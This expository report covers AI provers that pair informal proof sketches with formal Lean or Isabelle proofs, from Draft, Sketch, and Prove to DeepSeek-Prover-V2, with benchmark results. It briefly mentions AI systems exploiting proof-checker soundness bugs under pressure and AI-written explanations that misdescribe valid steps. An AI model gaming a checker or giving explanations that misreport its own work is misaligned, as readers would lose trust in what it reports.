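# AI theorem proving with an informal sketch and a formal proof

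## Informal proofs, formal proofs and what each can guarantee

Some AI systems that prove theorems write each proof in two forms. The informal proof is an argument in the mixture of English and symbols that mathematicians publish, and only readers or another model can check it. The formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, and software checks every step. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) gave this combination its present form by using a language model to turn informal proofs into outlines of formal ones. By late 2026, AI companies were releasing research mathematics as papers accompanied by Lean code.

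Pairing a formal proof with an informal sketch is meant to establish that a theorem holds and show people why. Whether this works depends on several questions that are easy to confuse: whether writing the sketch first helps a system find a proof, whether the sketch and the formal proof make the same argument, and whether someone who reads both understands the result.

An informal proof carries no guarantee beyond the care of the people who read it. Mathematicians cannot check every result their work depends on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. A proof written by a language model has no such reputation behind it. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reached the right answer through a wrong proof. Such errors are hard to spot without human inspection, and they became more common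 as the problems got harder.

### Proof assistants, kernels and tactics

A proof assistant is a program that people or AI systems use to write and check formal statements and proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the most widely adopted. Isabelle and Mizar are older. Each has a kernel, a small component that accepts or rejects proofs. Accidental errors in the automation around the kernel do little harm, because whatever the automation produces still has to pass the kernel.

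According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, one of the project's original goals was a small proof-checking kernel that others could reimplement. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one such reimplementation, a complete checker written in Lean itself. It runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

People seldom write in the kernel's own language. They write tactics, commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones or close it. Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction*, a tutorial, has a good small case. The theorem is that if n is even, then so is m times n:

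```
∀ m n : nat, even n → even (m * n)
```

Four tactics prove it, here in the syntax of Lean 3, an earlier version:

```
rintros m n ⟨k, hk⟩,
use m * k,
rw hk,
ring
```

In words, the proof goes as follows. Let m and n be natural numbers, and suppose n is even, so that n = 2k for some k (this fact is named hk). We will show that m·n is twice m·k. Replacing n by 2k leaves m·(2k) = 2·(m·k), which the tactic `ring` proves by routine algebra. An editor shows the current goal after each line, but someone reading only the text has to reconstruct it, which is a real burden in a proof of four hundred lines.

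The Lean command `sorry` closes any goal without a proof. Lean logs a warning and continues. Kyle Miller explained in a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, which records the Lean community's discussions, that `sorry` invokes a special axiom that proves anything, and that people read it as "unfinished" only by convention. Anything that depends on a `sorry` also depends on that axiom. An author can use `sorry` to plan a proof by stating the intermediate claims, leaving each one unproved, and having Lean check that the theorem would follow from them. Such a file is a formal sketch, and each unproved claim in it is a subgoal.

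### A checked proof of what statement?

A kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. Whether the formal statement expresses the theorem that people had in mind is outside its reach. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrated the gap on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He defined a statement under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
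```

The statement compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, a counterexample. The version in Mathematics in Lean avoids this by requiring the product of the three numbers to be nonzero.

Compiling a statement establishes only that it is meaningful. The Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* says that false statements are propositions but nonsensical ones are not. Buzzard's false version could at least never be proved. A more awkward case is a statement that is true and provable but differs slightly from the intended theorem, for instance because a definition is too narrow or a hypothesis too strong. Statement match means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the informal theorem. A Lean expert can often judge this at a glance, but Xena also warns that where the library lacks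 the definitions, the judgement may require reading thousands of lines of code before the proof begins.

Even with the right statement, "Lean accepted it" can mean several things. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes checks of increasing strictness:

- In the editor, a double tick beside a theorem means that the kernel accepted its proof, given everything the file imports. The tick appears even if an imported lemma rests on `sorry`.
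- The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps. For an ordinary finished proof it should list at most Lean's three standard axioms.
- A tool called lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches code that slipped a theorem in without a check.
- For the strictest check, someone writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, rechecks it outside, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement.

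The manual recommends the last of the four checks for high-risk situations, such as those involving "unaligned AI", and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. Even after all four checks, we still have to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, that the sandbox and the comparator work, that no single bug affects every checker used, and that the trusted statement was written correctly.

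Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, wrote in *A Synthesis of the Procedural and Declarative Styles of Interactive Theorem Proving* (2012) that with the best systems the only real danger is definitions that do not mean what their author thinks, in which case the mathematics is free of errors but is the "wrong" mathematics. That now looks a little optimistic, since Lean has had a soundness bug (a fault that could let a false theorem through) and pressure to produce proofs could lead AI systems to find another. Independent checkers can reduce the risk from such bugs, but checking that the formal statement matches the intended one takes someone who knows the mathematics.

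### The kernel ignores the route

Suppose the statement is right and the proof passes every check. It may still have nothing to do with the prose argument beside it.

Lean's type theory includes a rule called proof irrelevance, which makes any two proofs of the same proposition interchangeable. A one-line example in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) demonstrates it. Given two proofs h1 and h2 of a statement a, Lean proves h1 = h2 by `rfl`, the tactic for things that are equal by definition. The rule has good technical reasons, including that compiled programs can omit proofs. In a two-layer proof, Lean's acceptance of the code therefore doesn't show which argument the code makes.

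Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, take an example from Euclid. Proposition 6 of Book I says that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. Euclid argues by contradiction. If AB were longer than AC, cut off a piece DB of AB equal to AC; then the triangles DBC and ACB are congruent, so the smaller equals the larger, which is absurd. Mao and colleagues show three Lean proofs of this proposition:

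- The shortest reflects the triangle onto itself and reads off the equality. The point D never appears, and neither does a contradiction.
- One from an earlier project follows Euclid's outline but hands many of his sentences to a single automated command, which may take another route.
- Their own proof gives each sentence a named formal step, in Euclid's order.

Lean treats all three as equal. A reader who wanted to know whether *Euclid's* reasoning was sound would learn it only from the third.

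This report uses "step match" to mean how closely a formal proof follows the informal proof's argument, step by step. Mao and colleagues call this property faithfulness and argue that a perfect match is unattainable. For example, Euclid writes "Let AB be greater" without saying why the opposite case needs no separate treatment, but a formal proof has to supply the reason.

### Proofs that state claims and proofs that list commands

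Step match is easier to assess in some styles of formal proof than in others. The four tactics above are procedural, meaning that they list commands without showing the intermediate claims. A declarative proof states those claims. Mathematics in Lean gives a declarative version of the even-number theorem, with the line `have hmn : m * n = 2 * (m * k)` followed by the conclusion it supports, and a reader can follow it without running anything. The tutorial also proves the theorem with one call to Lean's simplifier, using rules about parity. The kernel accepts this proof too, but a reader learns from it only that the theorem is true.

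Legibility here means how well a human reader can follow, from the system's output, why the theorem is true. Designers of proof assistants worried about it long before language models. Isabelle's proof language, Isar, was an attempt at a readable format, which *Isabelle/Isar* places somewhere between raw logical objects and natural language. John Harrison's *Proof Style* adds that a good declarative style needs automation. If the author states only the steps a textbook would, the software has to fill in the rest.

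Proofs in the more readable, declarative style don't have to be longer. Wiedijk built an interface that automatically converts any procedural proof into a declarative one of similar size. But the converter may produce different intermediate claims from those a mathematician would have picked, so a converted proof isn't guaranteed to be as readable as its style suggests.

In 2003 Wiedijk proposed the formal proof sketch, a declarative proof with the justifications and tedious steps removed. It omits too much for a machine to check, but it counts as correct only if someone can complete it into a full formal proof. *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* works through several textbook proofs, starting with the irrationality of √2 from Hardy and Wright's number theory. The sketch follows their wording closely: a² is even, a is even, consider c such that a = 2c, and so on to the contradiction. The Mizar proof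 checker flags eight inferences it cannot accept. The completed proof is about thirty lines long, compared with fourteen for the sketch. The additions are facts that Hardy and Wright had no reason to mention, such as that the denominator b is not zero, and references to library lemmas.

Completing a sketch can also remove steps. In another of the ten, a short result in algebra, the informal proof reaches its conclusion through a chain of four equalities. Wiedijk's sketch keeps all four, but his finished proof has only two because the checker accepts it without the others.

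For large formalization projects, mathematicians use a blueprint, a prose outline that splits the proof into lemmas, records which lemmas depend on which, and links each to a formal statement. Because the blueprint shows where each lemma fits, a contributor can prove one without understanding the whole theorem. Mathematicians used a blueprint to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. According to the Simons Foundation, volunteers with a few spare hours took on one goal at a time, until 57 early-career researchers completed the rest at a workshop in June 2025.

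### Accuracy, attempts and length

Accuracy is the share of problems for which a system produces a correct proof of the intended statement. Researchers usually measure it on a fixed benchmark. miniF2F contains 488 formal statements of problems at high-school competition level, half for development and half for testing. PutnamBench contains formal statements of problems from the Putnam competition, a much harder annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

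A reported success rate is the share of formal statements proved, so it approximates accuracy on the informal problems only to the extent that the formal statements match them. Jiang and colleagues released fixes for numerous errors in miniF2F but ran their own experiments on the original statements so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

Reported rates also depend on how many attempts the system gets. Pass@k is the share of problems solved when a system may make k attempts at each. If a system solves a problem on 5 percent of independent attempts, that problem has a 5 percent chance of counting as solved at k = 1 and a more than 99 percent chance at k = 100, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts at a problem tend to repeat the same mistakes. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for formal proofs because the kernel can check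 every attempt automatically, whereas someone would have to read each informal proof to find a correct one. For both kinds of proof, comparing one system's pass@1 with another's pass@100 is meaningless.

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal text's length to the length of its informal original. Wiedijk named it after N.G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof checker Automath and observed that translating careful textbook mathematics into it lengthened the text by a factor that might be 10 or 20 but stayed constant through the book. Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* compares compressed files, so that indentation and long variable names don't distort the result, and reports a factor of 3.7 for a whole book on the foundations of arithmetic (155K of Automath against 42K of text).

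The factors in his later collection of cases, on the web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, range from 0.44 to 8.8, and most are near four. He suspected that people choose texts their system can handle. A Lean user's quick measurement in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020) gave 5,931 compressed bytes for the formal text and 1,159 for the informal one, a factor of about five.

AI-written proofs may be far longer. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports factors of around 1,000 for proofs about Turing machines that language models helped to formalize. This is a single unreviewed comment, and the field is known for tedious bookkeeping. Another commenter, who maintains a Lean library in the same area, thinks AI authorship affects the length much more than the subject does. If such factors became common, few people would read the formal proofs, and most readers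 would rely on the prose to understand the argument.

### Where the prose goes

Prose can be written before the code, as a plan. This is where it might raise accuracy, by breaking a hard goal into subgoals that automated tools can prove. A flawed plan may still lead to a valid formal proof, and the finished code need not follow the plan.

The informal proof can be included in the code as comments. The tutorial's even-number proof has a comment above each tactic, and Jiang and colleagues also copied segments of the informal proof into their sketches as comments. This puts each sentence next to the step it describes, so readers can notice a mismatch more easily. Lean skips comments when it compiles, so a false comment causes no error.

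The informal proof can also be written after the code, to explain a formal proof that already exists. It then can't help find that proof and is useful only to readers. A model may describe the argument in the code or a more familiar argument for the same theorem, and the result of the check would be the same because the kernel checks only the code.

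## 2022 to 2023: turning an informal proof into a formal sketch

Before 2022, AI provers mostly built formal proofs one step at a time. A language model suggested the next step and a search program explored the possibilities. These models learned from formal proofs, which are scarce. According to Jiang and colleagues, the largest collection, written in Isabelle, was less than 0.6 gigabytes. Informal mathematics is abundant, so they designed Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP) to use it, with prose serving as both a plan and comments in the code. Later systems prove far more than DSP and its immediate successors did, but the earlier experiments are still useful as attempts to measure what the prose contributed.

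### The three stages

DSP takes a problem that people have already stated both in prose and in Isabelle, so the system never has to translate the statement itself. It then works as follows:

1. Draft an informal proof. A person supplies it or a language model writes it.
2. Translate the draft into a formal sketch.
3. Run an automated prover on every gap in the sketch. If it closes them all, Isabelle checks the complete proof. If one gap stays open, the attempt fails.

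Jiang and colleagues took the human drafts from existing solutions to competition problems and wrote the missing ones themselves. They generated the model drafts with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and three sizes of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text.

Codex also did the translation in the second stage. It learned the format from a few examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting), without being trained for this task. The researchers wrote 20 examples, half in algebra and half in number theory, each containing a problem's informal and formal statements, an informal proof and a formal sketch. Each prompt contained three of these examples, drawn at random, followed by the new problem and its draft. In the examples, each piece of the informal proof appeared as a comment just above the code for it, and Codex followed this layout. Codex always produced its most likely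 continuation, so attempts at a problem differed only because the prompt contained different examples or, with model drafts, a different draft. Codex received no information about why earlier attempts had failed.

In the third stage, an automated prover tried to fill each gap without using a language model. It first tried 11 common tactics, such as `auto`, `simp` and `linarith`, and gave up on them after 10 seconds. It then ran Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main tool for finding proofs automatically, for up to two minutes. Sledgehammer translates a goal from Isabelle's expressive logic into simpler logics and passes it to several independent automated provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer reconstructs it inside Isabelle, so the kernel still checks the result. For instance, given the claim that any number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2, it returns a one-line proof citing the library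 facts that divisibility is transitive and that 4 is even.

Jiang and colleagues chose Isabelle partly because of Sledgehammer, which they considered more developed and effective than the equivalent tools in other proof assistants. Isabelle's large collection of existing proofs also gave language models a better chance of learning its syntax, and its declarative style suits formal sketches.

### From prose to claims: an example

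To illustrate the format, Jiang and colleagues use the theorem that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The proof completes the square:

28(a − 5/28)² = 28a² − 10a + 25/28

The left side is never negative, so the right side isn't either. Replacing 25/28 with 1 makes the right side larger, so 28a² − 10a + 1 ≥ 0, which rearranges to the theorem.

The informal proof takes this in smaller steps, and the sketch turns them into labelled claims:

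| Step in the informal proof | Claim in the formal sketch |
| --- | --- |
| It is enough to prove 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 | c0: 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 |
| Expand the square of a − 5/28 | c1: (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)² |
| Squares are at least 0, so the expansion is too | c2: 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)², using c1 |
| Multiply by 28 and simplify | c3: 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28(5/28)², using c2 |
| | c4: the same, with the square written as (5/28)·(5/28), using c3 |
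| | c5: 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28, using c4 |
| 25/28 is less than 1, so the result follows | c0 follows from c5, and then the theorem |

This leaves seven gaps for the automated prover: one for each of c1 to c5, one for the step from c5 to c0, and one for the theorem itself. All are routine algebra. The sketch uses three claims for the multiplication by 28, which the informal proof covers in one sentence.

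The sketch matches the informal proof closely enough that someone who knows no Isabelle could probably follow it. But the informal proof's suggestion to complete the square has no formal counterpart. Isabelle can check the proof without that suggestion, but a reader needs it to see where the number 5/28 comes from.

### Results on miniF2F

The experiments used all 488 miniF2F problems, with 100 queries to Codex per problem. A human draft therefore led to 100 sketches, while each of 100 model drafts led to one. These were the success rates on the 244 test problems:

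| Method | Problems proved |
| --- | --- |
| Sledgehammer alone | 10.4% |
| Sledgehammer and 11 tactics | 20.9% |
| Thor, a step-by-step prover, with extra training on machine-translated problems | 35.2% |
| DSP with human drafts | 39.3% |
| DSP with drafts by 540B Minerva | 38.9% |
| DSP with drafts by 62B Minerva | 37.7% |
| DSP with drafts by 8B Minerva or by Codex | 35.3% |
| DSP with human drafts, without comments | 36.5% |
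| DSP without informal proofs or comments | 34.0% |
| DSP with human drafts, without the automated prover | 30.3% |

With sketches, the automated prover proved nearly twice as many statements as it did alone. The comparison slightly overstates DSP's advantage, because the prover on its own tried to prove each statement directly, without a hundred different sketches to work from.

Human drafts and those of the largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, differed by only one in the number of test problems proved. That model was considerably better at mathematics than the 62-billion-parameter version, yet its drafts led to hardly any more proofs. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle had shifted from the drafts to the later stages, which were failing to make use of good drafts.

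### How much did the prose help?

The last three rows of the table come from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. Without informal proofs, DSP proved 13 fewer test problems, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that drafting is important. How the informal proofs helped is hard to tell from that figure alone, because removing them also removed the comments copied from them.

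The totals for all 488 problems are more informative. DSP proved 200 with human drafts and comments, 181 with human drafts but no comments, and 178 with neither. An informal proof that appeared only at the top of the prompt therefore added just three problems to the total, and on the validation half the success rate was lower with it (37.7 percent) than without any prose (38.9 percent). Nearly all the benefit came from placing each piece of prose beside the code for it. Each condition has only one reported figure, so differences of a few problems could be chance, but the drop from 200 to 181 is harder to attribute to chance.

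Without informal proofs, DSP still proved 34.0 percent of the test problems, compared with 20.9 percent for the automated prover alone. Most of DSP's gain therefore came from the sketches and repeated attempts. The informal proofs added less, because Codex could often devise a route by itself and write it directly as formal claims. The automated prover mattered more than the informal proofs. When Codex had to write complete proofs without the prover, the total fell to 154 problems, which full DSP reached after only seven attempts per problem.

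Jiang and colleagues added the comments to help Codex align the two languages, and they measured success by the number of proofs Isabelle accepted. They didn't test whether the output was easier for people to read, for example by asking readers to follow a proof with and without comments or to find a mistake in one. The comments may well have helped, since a comment above a claim can explain its purpose. But the lines that Sledgehammer filled in can be very hard to read. One line in a proof of an Olympiad problem calls an external prover with ten facts from the library, and no comment explains how they fit together.

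### Drafts that were useful but wrong

Jiang and colleagues remark that a draft only has to be useful for producing a good sketch, even if it isn't correct. They tested this by reading 50 Minerva drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs. Of these, 29 were entirely correct, 16 contained an identifiable wrong step, and 5 were nonsense that merely restated the conclusion.

In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the system made little use of the draft, and the automated prover found a proof by itself. One draft, for the problem of finding the remainder when 1529 is divided by 6, just asserted that the answer was 5 "by definition". In the other 8, Codex left out the faulty steps or replaced them with correct ones.

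*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* presents one example as a correction, but it also shows that an informal draft and its formal proof may have little in common. The theorem is Bernoulli's inequality, 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ for x > −1 and any natural number n. Minerva's draft used induction starting at n = 1, and its algebra was wrong. Codex started the induction at n = 0, as Isabelle's natural numbers require, and left the remaining step open. Sledgehammer closed that step by citing a library theorem called `Bernoulli_inequality`. The formal proof is valid, but it relies on a result that already contains the theorem and uses none of the draft's algebra.

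An accepted formal proof is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying informal draft is correct. Jiang and colleagues tried to strengthen this evidence by discarding every problem that the automated prover could solve without a sketch. Of the 27 remaining drafts, 21 were correct and 6 had small errors.

The sketches often followed their drafts. For the theorem that a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, Minerva's draft treated even and odd numbers separately, while the human draft went through the four possible remainders. Codex produced two different formal proofs, each with the structure of its draft. Jiang and colleagues give several such examples but do not measure how well the steps match across the benchmark.

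Correct human drafts could fail, too. The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The human draft uses the Euclidean algorithm in one line:

(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 1) = 1

Here (a, b) means the greatest common divisor of a and b. In one attempt, Codex copied the brackets into Isabelle, where they denote an ordered pair, and so produced a false claim that no prover could close. Minerva's draft spelled out the divisions instead:

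21n + 4 = 1·(14n + 3) + (7n + 1)

14n + 3 = 2·(7n + 1) + 1

Codex turned each equation into a claim, and the tactic `auto` proved both. Mathematicians might prefer the compact version, while a beginner would probably find Minerva's easier. A draft that suits an expert reader does not always suit the prover.

For a fixed number of sketches, writing more drafts worked better than translating the same draft repeatedly. When the researchers doubled the number of sketches to 200 per problem, the single human draft led to 203 proofs across the benchmark, and the 100 Minerva drafts led to 209.

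### Successors in 2023 and early 2024

Several groups kept most of this design and changed one part of it. (Researchers returned to the design again in 2025, under the name DSP+.)

In *Decomposing the Enigma*, Zhao, Li and Kong (2023) replaced the informal proof in the draft with a numbered list of subgoals, arguing that proofs written for people are not the best input for language models. One of their problems is to show that if n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, then 2n + 1 is divisible by 7. The list has three subgoals: write n as 7k + 3, substitute this into 2n + 1 and simplify, and show that the result is divisible by 7. In the sketch, each subgoal becomes a comment above a short block of claims.

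Their system proved 45.5 percent of the miniF2F test problems. It also used a diffusion model, which generates output by removing noise step by step, to choose and order the examples in the prompt. Removing only the diffusion model lowered the rate to 44.3 percent, while removing only the subgoal lists lowered it to 40.6 percent, so the form of the prose mattered more than the selection of examples. The lists are easy to skim, but they name the tasks and leave out most of the reasons, so a reader has to supply more of the argument.

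Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lyra*, left the draft alone and repaired the code. Their system made two kinds of correction. If a tactic failed, it tried Sledgehammer and the same 11 tactics in its place, since the model had often stated a true claim and picked the wrong tool to prove it. If the proof still failed, the system sent Isabelle's error messages back to the language model, GPT-4, and asked for a new version. With human drafts and 200 attempts, *Lyra* proved 51.2 percent of the test problems. Replacing tactics accounted for some of the gain, and the error messages helped much more in combination with it:

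| GPT-4 with human drafts, 200 attempts | Problems proved |
| --- | --- |
| Neither correction | 42.6% |
| Error messages only | 43.0% |
| Replacement tactics only | 45.9% |
| Both | 51.2% |

Zheng and colleagues also reran plain DSP with GPT-4 writing the sketches. With human drafts and 100 attempts, it proved 39.7 percent of the problems, compared with 39.3 percent for Codex. The stronger model made almost no difference on the test set until the system could repair its mistakes. The quality of the draft mattered more after the repairs. With both corrections and 200 attempts, the system proved 47.9 percent using GPT-4's own drafts, 3.3 points less than with human drafts.

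*LEGO-Prover* (2023) stored each verified lemma in a library and retrieved relevant ones for later proofs, whereas DSP discarded what it had proved after each problem. A separate process generalized stored lemmas and tried to prove others that the system had requested. The library eventually held 22,532 lemmas. The system proved 50.0 percent of the test problems with human drafts and 45.5 percent with drafts by GPT-4.

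The library's contribution was smaller. In an ablation with 50 attempts on the validation problems, it raised the success rate from 47.1 to 50.4 percent; the abstract of the 2024 conference version, by Wang and colleagues (2024), gives the improvement as 4.9 percent. In an inspection of 135 solved problems, only 24 percent of the proofs used retrieved lemmas, and about half of those copied a lemma directly. Named lemmas could make a long proof easier to read, but a borrowed lemma can also bypass the draft. In one example, the draft derives x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the system copied a lemma from its library that had already proved the same result.

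Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, also used the method to pick the right answer to a mathematical question. The usual technique was majority voting, in which a model writes many solutions and the most common answer is chosen. Their system had Minerva write 64 informal solutions per problem, translated each into Isabelle up to ten times, and counted only the solutions with an accepted formal proof. If there were none, it used the ordinary majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this beat majority voting by more than 12 percent.

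Here the system also had to write the formal statement, which DSP never did, so a mismatch between the formal and informal statements became a serious risk. If a problem asks for a positive x and the translation omits "positive", for example, the wrong answer x = ±2 may pass. The system used two filters to catch such errors. The first ran the automated prover on the statement's assumptions and discarded the statement if the prover derived a contradiction, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. The second prompted the language model to judge whether the translation was faithful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this second filter rejects some good translations and accepts some bad ones.

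Their system also treated an informal solution as verified whenever the formal proof of its answer passed. This is a reasonable way to choose an answer, but it is too lenient as a test of the reasoning, because many of the accepted proofs that Jiang and colleagues inspected had started from flawed drafts.

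## 2024 to 2025: provers that reason in prose before writing Lean

In Draft, Sketch, and Prove and its successors, one stage of the system wrote the informal proof as a separate document, and the next stage translated it. From 2024, researchers trained single models to write both the prose and the Lean code. The prose became part of the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its final output. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on everything written so far, so the prose can affect the code that follows.

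Training such a model requires examples of prose reasoning that leads to Lean code, and people have written very few. Mathlib contains finished proofs but little record of how their authors thought of them. Researchers therefore had other language models write the prose, usually starting from a working proof.

### A thought before each tactic

In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model that proves a theorem one tactic at a time and writes a short thought before each tactic. To get the first thoughts, they showed GPT-4 a goal and the tactic a human author had used, and asked for about two sentences of reasoning that led to the tactic without naming it. (GPT-4 did poorly when it had to reason its way to a tactic without being shown one.) This produced 52,438 thoughts for steps from 17,256 human-written proofs.

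After training a model with 7 billion parameters on these examples, Lin and colleagues used expert iteration: the model attempts many theorems, Lean checks the attempts, and the successful proofs become new training data, along with their thoughts. They also ran expert iteration on a model that wrote only tactics, which gives a fair comparison. These were the success rates on the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts, for two versions of the underlying model:

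| Training | Original model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactics only | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| Tactics only, with expert iteration | 30.7% | 43.0% |
| With GPT-4's thoughts | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| With thoughts and one round of expert iteration | 34.0% | 45.5% |

When models with and without thoughts both went through expert iteration, thoughts added 3.3 points for the original model and 2.5 for the stronger one. Some of this gain may come from GPT-4, since only the models with thoughts were trained on text it wrote.

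The benefit of the full method grew with the number of attempts. With one attempt, the model with thoughts proved 21.7 percent of the problems and the tactics-only model proved 20.9 percent; with 64 attempts, they proved 36.1 and 30.3 percent. Lin and colleagues suggest that thoughts make the attempts more varied. But thoughts worsened results with best-first search, the usual method for step-by-step provers, which always continues from the most promising partial proof. The search ranks partial proofs by the probability the model assigned to its own output, which may be a poor guide when much of that output is prose.

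The thoughts vary in how much they explain. One problem is to prove that for every positive n there are numbers m > n and p with m·p ≤ m + p. The model's proof takes m = n + 1 and p = 0. The thought before the second step gives the reason p = 0 satisfies the inequality. The thought before the first step is about general properties of natural numbers and gives no reason for choosing n + 1.

In another example, a thought contains a wrong calculation, but the proof is valid because Lean's `nlinarith` tactic does the calculation itself. Lin and colleagues see this as a benefit of combining a language model with a proof assistant. It helps accuracy, but a reader who relies on the thought gets a false explanation of a valid step.

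### Comments and longer reasoning in whole proofs

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that writes a whole proof at once. The researchers had noticed that models wrote out detailed deductions when solving problems in prose, but in Lean often relied on a few powerful tactics, which hide the reasoning and work less well on complex goals. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder V2, add comments to existing Lean proofs, with a complete informal solution at the top and a note on each step beside its tactics. The layout is similar to that of Draft, Sketch, and Prove, but here the formal proof came first and the prose was written to fit it.

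The model had two modes, one with this prose and one without, each selected by a different prompt. Xin and colleagues trained both with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. A proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

The prose made little difference. With 128 attempts, the model proved 51.6 percent of the miniF2F test problems with prose and 50.5 percent without. On ProofNet, a set of problems from undergraduate textbooks, the rates were 18.2 and 17.5 percent. These gaps are one or two times the standard deviation of the measurements. But the model had at most 2,048 tokens for prose and code together, which left little room for reasoning.

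Kimina-Prover Preview, released in April 2025, reasons at much greater length. Before the final proof, it writes a block of thinking that mixes prose with fragments of Lean. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the examples for Kimina-Prover's initial training also came from working backwards. The developers collected complete formal proofs with their informal counterparts, then had general reasoning models reconstruct the thinking in between. The 72-billion-parameter version proved 68.9 percent of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts and 80.7 percent with 8,192. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had reached 63.5 percent at best, with the help of a search program.

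### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to combine prose and proof

For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues created the training examples in the opposite order, with the prose first:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, receives a formal theorem. It analyses the problem in prose, splits the proof into steps and writes a formal sketch in Lean with a claim for each step.
2. The system turns each claim into a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as assumptions. A specialized prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove it, which costs much less than using the large model.
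3. If the small prover succeeds on every claim, the system combines the results into a complete proof.
4. The researchers keep the cases in which the small prover had failed to prove the theorem directly. They attach each complete proof to the prose that DeepSeek-V3 wrote in the first step, which gives them a few hundred examples of reasoning followed by a working proof.
5. They train a model with 671 billion parameters on these examples and on plain Lean proofs without reasoning.
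6. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes 32 proofs for each theorem, and Lean's verdict determines the reward.

The first three steps are close to Draft, Sketch, and Prove, with a language model in place of Sledgehammer. The subgoals also serve as training problems. Many theorems are too hard for a prover to learn from because every attempt fails, but their subgoals are easier problems on the same topic.

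The two-model pipeline proved 90.2 percent of the miniF2F validation problems, which the researchers used for training, and the final model proved 91.0 percent. Combining both jobs in one model therefore added little on those problems. On the test problems, which the researchers kept out of training, the final model proved 88.9 percent with 8,192 attempts.

### The same model with and without prose

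DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also has a mode that reasons first and a mode that writes Lean immediately. Ren and colleagues tested both, for the 671-billion-parameter model and for a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained partly on its outputs. These were the results on the miniF2F test problems:

| Model and mode | 1 attempt | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 | Average tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
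| 7B, without chain of thought | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 442.6 |
| 7B, with chain of thought | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% | 4,488.5 |
| 671B, without chain of thought | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 761.8 |
| 671B, with chain of thought | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% | 6,751.9 |

The chain of thought helped at every number of attempts, but as with Lean-STaR, it helped least with a single attempt. For the large model, the advantage grew from 2.4 points at one attempt to 10.6 at 8,192.

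The two modes also differed on four other benchmarks. This table gives the results for the largest number of attempts reported, with the mode without a chain of thought first in each pair:

| Benchmark | Attempts | 7B | 671B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofNet, undergraduate textbook problems | 1,024 | 24.7% → 29.6% | 31.2% → 37.1% |
| ProverBench, contest and textbook problems | 512 | 49.5% → 51.7% | 52.3% → 59.1% |
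| CombiBench, combinatorics | 16 | 8 → 10 problems | 9 → 12 problems |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 23 → 11 problems | 16 → 49 problems |

The one reversal is on PutnamBench, where the small model appeared to do twice as well without reasoning. Ren and colleagues presented this as an unexpected skill, saying that the small model had proved 13 problems that the large one could not, often with functions for the sizes of sets that the large model never used.

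The two sample proofs they printed suggest otherwise. One is meant to show that if an n × n matrix of entries 1 and −1 has mutually orthogonal rows, then any a × b block containing only 1s satisfies ab ≤ n. The proof rewrites ab and n as sizes of sets and closes the inequality between them with `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a suitable lemma. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows, and the theorem is false without that condition.

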